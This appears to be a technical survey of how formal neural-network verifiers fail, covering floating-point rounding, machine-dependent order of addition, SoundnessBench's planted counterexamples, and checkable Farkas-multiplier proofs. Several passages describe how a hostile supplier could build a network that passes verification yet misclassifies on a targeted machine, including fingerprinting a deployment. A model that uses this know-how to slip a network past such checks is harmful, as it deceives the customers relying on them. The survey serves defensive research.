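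Verifiers can also fail on networks that nobody designed to fool them. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had seen MIPVerify return undefined values on networks from which they had removed some weights, a common way of making a network smaller. Number formats with fewer digits make rounding errors larger. Rounding errors also affect *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most frequent answer and calculates a certified radius that is correct with high probability. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2023) constructs a case in which this method certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.8.

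The rarity of false certificates among ordinary networks is no protection against a supplier who wants a bad network to pass, because the supplier chooses the weights. The errors can also be large, as the gap between 4.38% and 100% shows. Zombori and colleagues expect that official bodies will one day certify AI systems and may use verifiers to do so. Jia and Rinard describe a customer who runs a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. In both situations, the verifier is used because the supplier's word isn't enough.

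As a safety buffer, a developer might verify a radius of 0.1 but claim only 0.09999. This will usually be enough for a network that was not designed to exploit rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing, because a hostile designer can enlarge the effect of rounding on the scores until it exceeds any fixed buffer.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* argues that for SMT and MILP verifiers "the problem is not fundamental", because their developers can adapt them to account for rounding. That is right in principle, and Jia and Rinard discuss three ways to do it:

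- An exact MILP solver removes verifier rounding, as long as the verifier also computes its limits on each neuron exactly. When they wrote, nobody had tried this on neural networks, and they expected it to be too slow. Execution rounding would remain, because no deep-learning library they knew of could run a network exactly.
- A solver that always rounds in the safe direction is cheaper. It can cover execution rounding too, if the verifier adds a bound on the deployed network's errors. That bound depends on how the machine computes, so switching to the Winograd algorithm or to BFloat16 could invalidate the proof.
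- Restricting the network to a coarse grid of values makes execution errors harmless. If the exact result must be a multiple of 0.01 and the machine's error is at most 0.004, a computed 3.1437 can only stand for 3.14, and rounding to the nearest multiple recovers it. The developer has to train the network for this from the start, and such training had received much less study.

The dependence on the machine is the hardest part to remove. Zombori and colleagues point out that when the order of addition varies from run to run, the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of terms. A sound verifier would have to cover every order the machine might use.

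## Networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them

The failures described so far needed either an error in the verifier's own arithmetic or, in most cases, a margin close to zero. Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that neither is necessary. A verifier can bound the real-number network correctly, allow for every rounding error in its own calculation, and still certify a network that misclassifies almost every image on the machine that runs it.

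### The deployed verification problem

The usual specification is about real numbers. Szász and colleagues replace it with a statement about the network as it runs:

```
for every input x in the region that the machine can represent
and every margin z that the machine can compute from x:    z ≥ 0
```

The outputs a network can produce on a machine depend on the *environment*, which includes the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware, the software libraries and the order of operations. Some environments are partly random, so the same input can produce several outputs. All of them must be safe, even those that almost never occur. Szász and colleagues call a verifier *practically sound* if it never reports a proof that all these outputs are safe when one of them is not. They call it *theoretically sound* if it is sound for the real-number network.

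The example network shows that the two problems can have different answers. If we change its constant from 2.5 to 2 and let a tie pass, as Szász and colleagues do, the specification holds for the real-number network, whose minimum margin is exactly 0. It also holds on a 32-bit machine that adds a1 and a2 before subtracting, because rounding never pushes their sum above 2. But on a 32-bit machine that subtracts a1 and a2 one at a time, it fails at the point used in the earlier rounding examples, although the weights and the number format are the same.

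### Why machines add in different orders

A neuron's z is a sum with one term per input. There are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers, counting every way of pairing them up. Machines use only a few of these orders, but different machines use different ones.

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured the effect on image classifiers. They used the same version of TensorFlow to run the same trained networks on the same inputs on 75 platforms, which differed in processor type, number of cores or amount of memory. A single network and input produced up to 26 different lists of class probabilities.

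On ordinary processors, the main cause of the differences was the width of the instructions that process several numbers at once. A 256-bit register holds eight 32-bit numbers and a 512-bit register holds sixteen, so a program can keep eight or sixteen running totals and combine them at the end. The two groupings produce different rounding errors. The number of cores also matters because the software divides the work among them. When Schlögl and colleagues compared several Intel and AMD designs, they counted five different outputs with two cores and three with 32. With more cores, each core's share of the work became too small for the widest instructions, so some of the differences disappeared.

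Each of the 64 platforms without a graphics processor always gave the same output for the same input, but 39 of the 99 outputs from the 11 graphics processors were not repeatable. A graphics processor has several algorithms for a convolution, and TensorFlow picks one for each layer by timing the candidates just before the first input. It times each candidate only once, so other work on the computer can change which one it picks. In 33 runs on one NVIDIA P100 with the same data, TensorFlow chose six different sequences of algorithms, which gave four different outputs.

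The *batch size*, the number of inputs that the machine processes together, also affects the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core of a graphics processor busy, so each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results. The result for one input can therefore depend on how many others are processed with it.

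On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many people are using the server, which no single user can know. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running a language model, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses.

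Parallel execution can make the order of additions random. In an *atomic addition*, each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which core is fastest that time. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model that is generating text typically performs no atomic additions, although people often blame them for unrepeatable answers. Schlögl and colleagues also ruled out such races between cores in their own tests. The cause matters to an engineer who wants to remove the variation, but a verifier that cannot predict the order has the same problem whether the cause is a race, a timing test or the number of other users.

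### The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1

Szász and colleagues prove their main results with the simplest possible case, a sum of constants. In the 64-bit format, where neighbouring numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares what the machine computes with what interval arithmetic gives when its endpoints are rounded outward:

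| Order | 64-bit result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

If the machine computes 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right, it loses both ones to rounding and returns 2⁵³. If the verifier adds the ones first, every step is exact and its interval is the single point 2⁵³ + 2. That interval is correct for the real-number sum, but it does not contain the machine's result.

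Szász and colleagues state two propositions that this example illustrates:

- If the verifier computes its intervals in the machine's own order and number format, the machine's result always lies inside them. At every step, the exact rule of the machine gives a value between the one rounded down and the one rounded up, so the intervals keep containing the machine's values until the end.
- If the environment allows every order, there are inputs and an order for which the interval misses a result that the machine can produce. This is true for each of the standard rounding rules.

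The first proposition also suggests a way to deal with an unknown order. If the verifier follows the order that gives the smallest possible result, its lower bound is valid for all the others. The difficulty is finding that order. Starting with the largest number works for 2⁵³, 1 and 1, but not for 2⁵³, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25. There, each addition to the large number rounds up and the total is 2⁵³ + 6, whereas adding the small numbers first gives 2⁵³ + 4. (The interval for the largest-first order is [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 6], which still contains both totals. The example therefore refutes the rule without producing a false certificate.)

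Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general. They point to a very similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, which Kao and Wang proved in 2000 to be NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs. Approximating the worst order would not be good enough, because an attacker could exploit the remaining error. However, a verifier doesn't strictly need the worst order, since any valid lower bound on all the orders would do. Szász has since announced verifiers designed to handle the changing order.

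### Why tighter bounds do not help

The linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness. They improve on intervals by tracking shared inputs, but a sum of constants has no inputs to track. The verifier builds a formula for the sum and evaluates it with intervals, in whatever order its code uses.

Another family of verifiers uses *zonotopes*. A zonotope describes each neuron as a central value plus multiples of error terms that neurons can share. Sharing these terms preserves some of the relationships between the neurons' values. For constants, the shared terms vanish and only an interval remains. DeepZ, a zonotope verifier, widens that interval at each addition to allow for rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, it widens the interval by about 2⁻⁵² of the size of each number, which is about 2 for a number as large as 2⁵³.

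The allowance covers every order of adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1, but not every order of adding 2⁵³ and nine ones. If the verifier adds the ones first, its lower bound is still above 2⁵³ after the widening, while a machine that starts from 2⁵³ and adds the ones one at a time loses each to rounding and returns exactly 2⁵³. Widening the interval makes it less likely to miss a machine's result, but doesn't guarantee that it contains every result.

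### The 2025 experiment

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered the small convolutional MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues had used. They made five versions, each with an added component that responds to the environment and not to the image. In some environments the component has no effect, and the network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly. In others it shifts the network's answers to the wrong class, and accuracy falls to 0.11%. The remaining 0.11% are images that the original network got wrong and the shift happens to correct.

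Two of the versions depend on precision: one fails in 32-bit arithmetic and the other in 64-bit. The other three depend on the order of additions, and Szász and colleagues designed them to be increasingly hard for a verifier to catch. They ran these three in eight environments, covering every combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images).

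They then ran ten verifier configurations, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly, DeepZ and several versions of α,β-CROWN, on the altered networks, using the first 100 test images at radius 0.1. The complete verifiers certify 97 of these images on the original network, but a practically sound verifier should certify none on the altered ones.

| Test | Where the network failed | Configurations that caught it |
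|---|---|---|
| Precision | at the precision the verifier did not use | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easiest | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order, middle | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | none of the 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

The clearest failure involves numerical precision. Nine of the ten configurations calculate in 64 bits, and they certified between 94 and 97 images on a network that misclassifies nearly every image when run in 32 bits, the usual format for deployment. The tenth, a 32-bit version of β-CROWN, wrongly certified images on the network that fails in 64 bits.

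A small change in the environment can affect the network's behaviour. In the easiest order test, using PyTorch on the same graphics processor throughout, the network misclassified almost every image when it received them one at a time but worked normally on batches of ten.

Every configuration caught that network, but partly by luck. Bounds computed from left to right, the most common order, happen to include the harmful value. MIPVerify and MN-BaB, another complete verifier, had already triggered the wrong behaviour in their own calculations, so they were analysing a network that misclassified everything. On the middle test, the four verifiers that succeeded were DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two complete verifiers built on them, RefinePoly and RefineZono. Szász and colleagues suggest that these verifiers' allowance for rounding made their intervals wide enough, or that their code happened to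 add the numbers in a different order. All four failed on the hardest test, so their success on the middle one was not evidence of a guarantee.

The failures on the hardest test do not mean that the certificates were wrong for any machine in the experiment, because the harmful order, though possible, was not used by any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should account for all orders, since it is very hard to work out which ones a complex environment can use. That is reasonable for a verifier that claims to cover any machine, but a user who knows exactly which machine will run the network may not need so much.

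The configurations also differed in how well they accounted for rounding. The α,β-CROWN versions do not account for rounding errors in their own arithmetic, and MN-BaB only adds a small constant in certain places. DeepPoly and DeepZ allow for rounding, so their failures on the precision test and the hardest order test are better evidence for the general claim. By comparison, the network that Zombori and colleagues built to make MILP solvers fail produced wrong results in only three of the eight configurations that could process it, and all three use some form of optimisation.

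### What the supplier needs

The argument assumes a supplier who chooses the weights to deceive. In ordinary networks, differences between machines rarely change the predicted class. Schlögl and colleagues report one input that was classified as "shirt" on three processors, with confidences that differed only in the eighth decimal place. Another was classified as "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 on two Intel processors, but as "coat" with 0.49999996 on an AMD processor.

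Language models show more variation because they make hundreds of choices in a row, and each one affects the next. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model for a thousand answers to the same prompt, always taking the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". An image classifier makes only one choice per image, so it has far fewer chances to land on a near tie.

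To get past a verifier and still cause harm, a hostile supplier would also need fairly exact knowledge of the library, the processor and the batch size. Precision is easy to guess, since most deployed networks run in 32 bits or fewer and most verifiers in 64, but the order of additions is harder. In the experiment, every verifier caught the network that failed in the most environments, and the network that no verifier caught never failed.

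Some of this information can be recovered from a network's output. Schlögl and colleagues could identify each of their graphics processors from the numerical details of its output alone, and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar traces to recognise the systems that serve language models. A supplier who can query the deployed system could use such traces to choose the target for a later update to the weights.

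The customer can catch the networks in this experiment by running a few test images on the machine that will be used, since a network with 0.11% accuracy would fail at once. But the test has to match the real conditions exactly, including the batch size. Szász and colleagues add that a supplier could restrict the bad behaviour to particular inputs, which an accuracy test would probably miss. The very large weights in these networks are easy to spot, but the researchers expect a supplier could make them less conspicuous. They describe their motivation as theoretical, and the experiment is best read as proof that a guarantee is missing, not as evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

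### Fixing the order of operations

Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect that building one would require strong assumptions about the environment, the most useful being that the machine is deterministic. If the machine always uses the same order of operations and the verifier knows that order, then intervals computed in that order, with the machine's precision and rounding rule, are sound for the deployed network.

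Ordinary processors nearly meet the requirement of a constant order, as the 64 repeatable platforms showed. Intel's *Floating Point Conditional Numerical Reproducibility on CPU and GPU* describes a mode of the company's mathematics library that gives the same results from run to run if the calls come from a single program and the number of threads stays constant. A stricter mode removes the condition on threads for some functions. TensorFlow has a similar option, which uses the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. But graphics processors differ in which algorithms they support, so two of them can still give different results.

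Higher precision reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. When Schlögl and colleagues converted a network from 32 to 64 bits, the number of different outputs across a set of processors fell from nine to four.

On servers for language models, adding numbers in a fixed order can be slow. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the main operations whose order does not depend on the batch size. With these, a test of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, and matrix multiplication alone was about 20% slower. According to *CoRun* (2026), they are slower because the software has to split its sums to keep the order constant, even when the batch is large enough to keep every core busy, and then do extra work to combine the pieces. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output slowed down the ten others in its batch, and total output per second fell by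 56%.

Later work has made the slowdown much smaller. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast routines already use an order of operations that does not depend on the batch, and that results vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes only the few values that control this switching. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a server with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two widely used servers. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) addresses one narrow operation, which uses the small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task, and reports a performance loss of 1.5% to 1.7% against a version with atomic additions.

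These figures come from models far too large for any current verifier. Many of the networks that verifiers can handle, such as the aircraft controllers with 300 ReLUs, are small enough that running them on one processor core in a fixed order is unlikely to be too slow.

A deterministic machine guarantees only that the result stays the same, so the order still has to be determined separately. Xin and colleagues found that the source code doesn't show which routines agree. Two settings of the same routine disagreed on 31 of 32 values, while in another case, 18 configurations agreed to the last bit with the one that a deterministic mode uses. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that two systems with fixed orders can still disagree if those orders differ.

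A published order of addition would be much more useful to a verifier. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that adds numbers in pairs according to a fixed binary tree, however many graphics processors share the work. The method was designed to make training and deployment agree, but an interval verifier could follow the same tree. Linear bounds are harder to adapt because they merge the weights of successive layers, so many of the verifier's sums have no counterpart on the machine.

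The alternative is to make the order irrelevant. *Exact accumulation* keeps enough digits to add all the terms without rounding, then rounds only the final total. The sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 is then 2⁵³ + 2 in any order, and a verifier has to account for only one rounding per sum. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes a related method in NVIDIA's libraries that gives identical sums on different graphics processors but takes 20% to 30% longer on large problems.

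Even with a fixed order, a certificate applies to a set of weights running on a particular machine. Detent's guarantee, for example, applies to one deployment and one version of the server software. A new processor, a library update or a change in batch size can alter the order and invalidate the proof, much as a change of hardware altered the replayed counterexamples in the 2025 competition. A certificate for a deployed network would therefore have to state the environment it covers, and somebody would have to check that the network still runs in it.

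## Errors in the verifiers' code, and proofs that a second program can check

An ordinary programming mistake in the verifier can produce a false proof, even without rounding errors or a hostile supplier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that bugs in them are inevitable.

Programmers usually look for bugs by running a program on problems whose answers they know. This is hard to do for a verifier's proofs, because a proof covers infinitely many inputs and nobody knows the right answer for the difficult instances on which new tools are said to beat the others. Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, no tool found one on a benchmark of vision transformers that the α,β-CROWN team had proposed, and Marabou reported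 that it had proved every instance. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this claim later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in the way Marabou used an external solver.

### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench is a set of 26 small networks, each with known points that it misclassifies. A verifier has a bug if it claims that a network is robust in a region containing one of these points. For each network, Zhou, Shen and colleagues generated 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, and set the robustness radius to 0.2 or 0.5. For ten of the inputs, they picked a nearby point to become a counterexample. This point differs from the input by 98% to 100% of the radius in every coordinate, so it lies close to a corner of the box of allowed inputs. The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every robustness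 claim is false.

The planted points also have to escape attacks, because a verifier whose opening attack succeeds never reaches the code under test. The training loss therefore has two parts, which conflict:

- One part raises the score of the wrong class at the planted point until it leads by 0.01. Without this cap the lead would keep growing, which makes the point easier for an attack to find.
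- The other part is adversarial training around all 20 inputs. Training on new attack points tended to undo the resistance to earlier ones, so the program keeps the attack points from the last 300 passes and trains on all of them.

Both techniques are necessary. On one network design, using both left an average of 5.8 to 10 hidden counterexamples out of ten, depending on which of four settings was used. Without the cap, the average was at most 1.2, and without the stored attack points, it was zero.

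After training, Zhou, Shen and colleagues ran stronger attacks, with 1,000 random restarts and 5,000 steps, and discarded every planted point the attacks found, which left 206 of the 260. On the two networks where they measured the distance, the nearest correctly classified point was on average less than 0.001 from a planted point. But the target lead of 0.01 is far larger than the rounding errors expected in such small networks, so rounding is unlikely to explain a false proof here.

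They tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, allowing 100 seconds per instance. The table gives the number of false proofs on the five networks where any occurred. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can split either neurons or the input region, and the figures in brackets are for splitting the input region.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
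| Average pooling, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 (6) | 9 (3) | 0 |
| Tanh (a smooth alternative to ReLU), 75 inputs | 10 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued no false proofs, though neither could process the transformers.

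α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks because both compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the mean of the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. On a row of five numbers, a window three wide gives three averages if it moves one place at a time, but only one if it moves three places. When the step and the width differed, auto_LiRPA gave no warning and returned wrong bounds.

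Comparing the two tools would not have revealed this bug. Across the average-pooling networks, both claimed proofs for 75% of the inputs without planted counterexamples when splitting neurons, and 70% when splitting the input region. PyRAT and Marabou proved none of them. On an ordinary benchmark, the two tools would have looked strong, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation of their results.

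The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both tools have adopted the corrected version. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, but Marabou's developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's solver for quadratic programmes.

A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still have serious bugs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. One bug shrank the input region and the limits on each neuron by a fixed percentage. Shrinking the region by just over 2% excludes every planted counterexample, but the first false proof appeared only at 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. At smaller percentages, the tools were probably too weak to prove anything on these networks in the time allowed. Another bug discarded a random share of the cases that the search opened, and produced no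 false proof until the share reached 38% to 45%. The researchers count these detections as a success, but a bug that discarded 1% of cases would probably go undetected.

The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, the benchmark that Manino built from logical formulas. The formulas determine the right answers, so half of SAT ReLU's specifications are known to be true. SoundnessBench has no specifications known to be true, because nobody knows for certain whether the inputs without planted counterexamples are robust. However, SAT ReLU covers fewer kinds of network. For example, translating a formula into a network doesn't require average pooling, so SAT ReLU would not have exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA.

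### A proof made of multipliers

Tests can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Proving the verifier's code correct would show this, but Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers such a proof close to infeasible for a mature tool. The alternative is for the verifier to produce a proof object each time it returns "proved", and for a much simpler program to check that object.

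Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof objects to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, and knew of no earlier verifier that produced them. Like Reluplex, Marabou solves linear constraints and splits on a ReLU's state when it has to. Its proof object is a tree with the original query at the root and a branching for every split. Each leaf is a case in which the linear constraints alone have no solution, and it contains a list of numbers that proves this.

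The numbers come from *Farkas' lemma*, a theorem about linear constraints. If a set of linear equations and bounds on the variables has no solution, there are always numbers by which to multiply the equations so that their sum plainly contradicts the bounds. Anyone who has these numbers can repeat the calculation.

In the example network, let s stand for a1 + a2. A violation needs s ≥ 2.5. In the leaf where both neurons are active, the proof consists of five multipliers, all equal to 1:

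```
x1 + x2 - z1 = 0      × 1
x1 - x2 - z2 = 0      × 1
z1 - a1 = 0           × 1    (first neuron active)
z2 - a2 = 0           × 1    (second neuron active)
a1 + a2 - s = 0       × 1

sum:  2·x1 - s = 0
```

By the last line, s equals 2·x1, so 2·x1 must be at least 2.5 for a violation to occur. But x1 is at most 1, so 2·x1 is at most 2. The left-hand side is therefore at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and cannot be 0.

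The multipliers don't have to be exact. If rounding had changed the first one to 0.9, the sum would be 1.9·x1 − 0.1·x2 + 0.1·z1 − s. With z1 at most 2, this is at most 1.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 2.5 = −0.3, which is still a contradiction. A verifier can therefore search for multipliers in fast floating-point arithmetic, and any set that passes an exact check is a valid proof. If the multipliers are too far off, the check fails and warns the user.

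The case z1 ≤ 0 needs only the last equation. In this case a1 is 0 and a2 is at most 2, so a1 + a2 − s is at most −0.5. The limit a2 ≤ 2 needs its own proof because it depends on the ReLU as well as the linear equations. Marabou stores such a limit as a *lemma*, which consists of multipliers that prove z2 ≤ 2 and the name of the rule that carries this limit over to a2. For the remaining leaf, where z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the proof is the same with the neurons swapped.

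That last leaf is also useful for the search. Its contradiction uses a2 = 0 and a1 ≤ 2, but not the assumption that the first neuron is active, so no counterexample can have the second neuron inactive, whatever the first one does. Isac, Barrett and colleagues suggested using multipliers to learn such conflicts. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that is built on this idea and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. The few other verifiers that produce proofs use their own formats.

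Checking a tree is much simpler than finding one. The checker confirms that the root matches the query, that each split covers both states of a ReLU, that each lemma follows a permitted rule and that the multipliers in each leaf give a contradiction. It never solves a linear programme or chooses a split, so it can omit the verifier's most complicated parts.

### How large the proofs are

Isac, Barrett and colleagues tried their method on 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou reported 113 of them as proved, and those proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed on 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, spread over 16 queries. The researchers passed those 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds each that they contained no counterexample. Marabou had reached the right conclusion on these leaves but had computed some of the multipliers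 incorrectly.

Recording the proofs increased the running time by only 5.7% on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than the original search. But Marabou ran without the parts that could not yet produce proofs, so the comparison leaves out any speed lost by switching them off.

Memory is a bigger problem. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), an average ACAS Xu proof held about 302,000 lists of multipliers, counting leaves and lemmas. Each list has one entry for each of the roughly 600 equations an ACAS Xu network needs. Stored in full as 64-bit numbers, the lists would take about 1.5 gigabytes. With 16 gigabytes of memory, Marabou ran out on 57 of 180 queries.

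Many of the lemmas are unnecessary, because Marabou records each one as soon as it finds it, before it is clear whether any contradiction will use it. The new method works backwards from each leaf and deletes lemmas that no leaf depends on. It also deletes a lemma if the contradiction still holds without it. Suppose that, in the example's case z1 ≤ 0, Marabou had started with the limit a2 ≤ 2.4 and used a lemma to tighten it to 2. Without the lemma, a1 + a2 − s would be at most −0.1 instead of −0.5. This is still negative, so the method can delete the lemma.

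These are the averages for four of the benchmarks, before and after minimisation:

| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers | Time to verify | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 s → 295 s | 66 s → 8 s |
| cersyve, control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 s → 93 s | 14 s → 3 s |
| CORA, an MNIST network with 1,750 ReLUs | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 s → 1,583 s | 1,633 s → 266 s |
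| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 s → 14.9 s | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |

On the CORA network, checking an unminimised proof took longer than finding it. On ACAS Xu, the simplest version of minimisation, which only deletes lemmas that nothing depends on, raised the number of proofs from 82 to 107. No query ran out of memory, although 29 reached the five-hour time limit. Minimisation can't remove leaves from the proof tree.

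*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes verifying a simplified network whose behaviours include all those of the original. One part of the proof shows that the simplified network does include all those behaviours, and the other shows that it meets the specification. The method first searches for a simplified network that meets the specification and only then produces a proof, so any verifier can be used for the search.

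### A checker with its own proof

With a proof object, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody had proved it correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a new one in Imandra. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so developers can prove theorems about the same code they run. It also calculates with exact numbers of any length.

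Their theorem says that if the checker accepts a tree, then no assignment of values satisfies the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. The proof follows the shape of the tree:

1. At a leaf, suppose that a solution existed. It would make every equation zero, so any weighted sum of the equations would be zero too. But the checker has confirmed that this sum is negative for all values within the bounds, so there is no solution.
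2. At a split, every solution of the larger problem has the ReLU either active or inactive, so it must also solve one of the two smaller problems. If neither has a solution, the larger one has none.
3. Applying the second step repeatedly, from the leaves up to the root, shows that the original query has no solution.

The proof needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. The other half, that such multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, matters for a verifier that has to find them. The checker rejects any proof whose multipliers are missing or wrong.

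Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 456 proofs about two small networks, one with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and one with 32 that steers a robot. Both checkers accepted all of them, but Imandra was much slower:

| Network | Marabou finds the proof | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

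They attribute most of the difference to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search. Better data structures might reduce the slowdown.

The tests covered only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, and the researchers switched off the lemmas that Marabou derives from ReLUs. The Imandra code can process these lemmas, but the correctness theorem does not yet cover them. The gap is significant because Marabou relies on the lemmas for larger networks.

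### Proofs from other verifiers

Marabou's proof objects depend on its simplex solver, but other verifiers split problems in much the same way, as the example network showed. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Dwyer and two NeuralSAT developers, Duong and Nguyen, use this similarity to define *activation pattern tree proofs*, a format that does not depend on a particular verifier. They also give a checking algorithm and prove it correct. They report that existing verifiers can produce these proofs efficiently and that their checker clearly outperformed earlier work on 400 problems from 16 networks.

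Bound propagation could also supply its own multipliers, since α,β-CROWN's bounds are valid for any permitted α and β. A second program could take the final values of α and β and recompute the bound exactly. It would also have to check the limits on every neuron, which would probably be most of the work.

Desmartin and colleagues note that Marabou can't yet produce proofs for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which it has to approximate. Komendantskaya adds that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees produce no proof objects for a second program to check.

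### What a checked proof still takes for granted

The Imandra theorem starts from a list of equations, bounds and ReLUs. Other software produces that list from the network file and the specification, and the user has to trust that software. If it misread the step of a pooling layer, as auto_LiRPA did, the checker could accept a valid proof about the wrong network. The 2022 version of Marabou also simplified the query before it began recording its proof, so the checker would not catch a mistake at that stage either. Desmartin and colleagues hope to extend their proof to cover the translation from a specification language called Vehicle.

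The user also has to trust Imandra itself and the computer it runs on. This is still much less to trust than a whole verifier, and many people have reason to examine a general-purpose theorem prover.

Even if the translation is correct and the checker is perfect, the proof does not account for rounding when the network runs, because the equations describe the network in real-number arithmetic. With the constant 2.00000001 from the earlier rounding example, the same five multipliers give at most −0.00000001 in the leaf where both neurons are active. The exact checker correctly accepts the proof, but a 32-bit machine can still give the wrong class because z1 = x1 + x2 does not always hold exactly on that machine.

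## Certificates that hold for floating-point execution

To certify the deployed network, a verifier must allow for every rounding error the network can make on every input in the region. Few tools attempt this. Murray does it for one of the least computationally demanding kinds of verification, which needs only a single number describing how sensitive the network is.

### The Lipschitz check

That number is the *Lipschitz constant* L, the same kind of bound that certifies billion-parameter image classifiers. The margin can change by at most L for each unit of ℓ2 distance, so an input with margin m is robust at radius ε if, for every rival class,

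```
m > L·ε
```

For the example network at the origin, with L = 2 and an ℓ2 radius of 1, the check succeeds because 2.5 > 2.

A certifier computes L once per network by multiplying the *spectral norms* of the weight matrices. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Both layers of the example have a spectral norm of √2. L is valid everywhere in the input space, so it usually overstates the sensitivity near any particular input.

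Software can only approximate a spectral norm, and an estimate that is too low would make the certificates unsound. *Gram iteration* approaches the true value from above. It starts with the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, which is never below ‖W‖. It then computes WᵀW, whose spectral norm is ‖W‖², makes the same estimate for that matrix, and takes the square root. Repeating the step tightens the estimate. For the example's first layer, the first four estimates are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48. After 12 rounds the estimate is 1.4143, compared with a true value of 1.4142.

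### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

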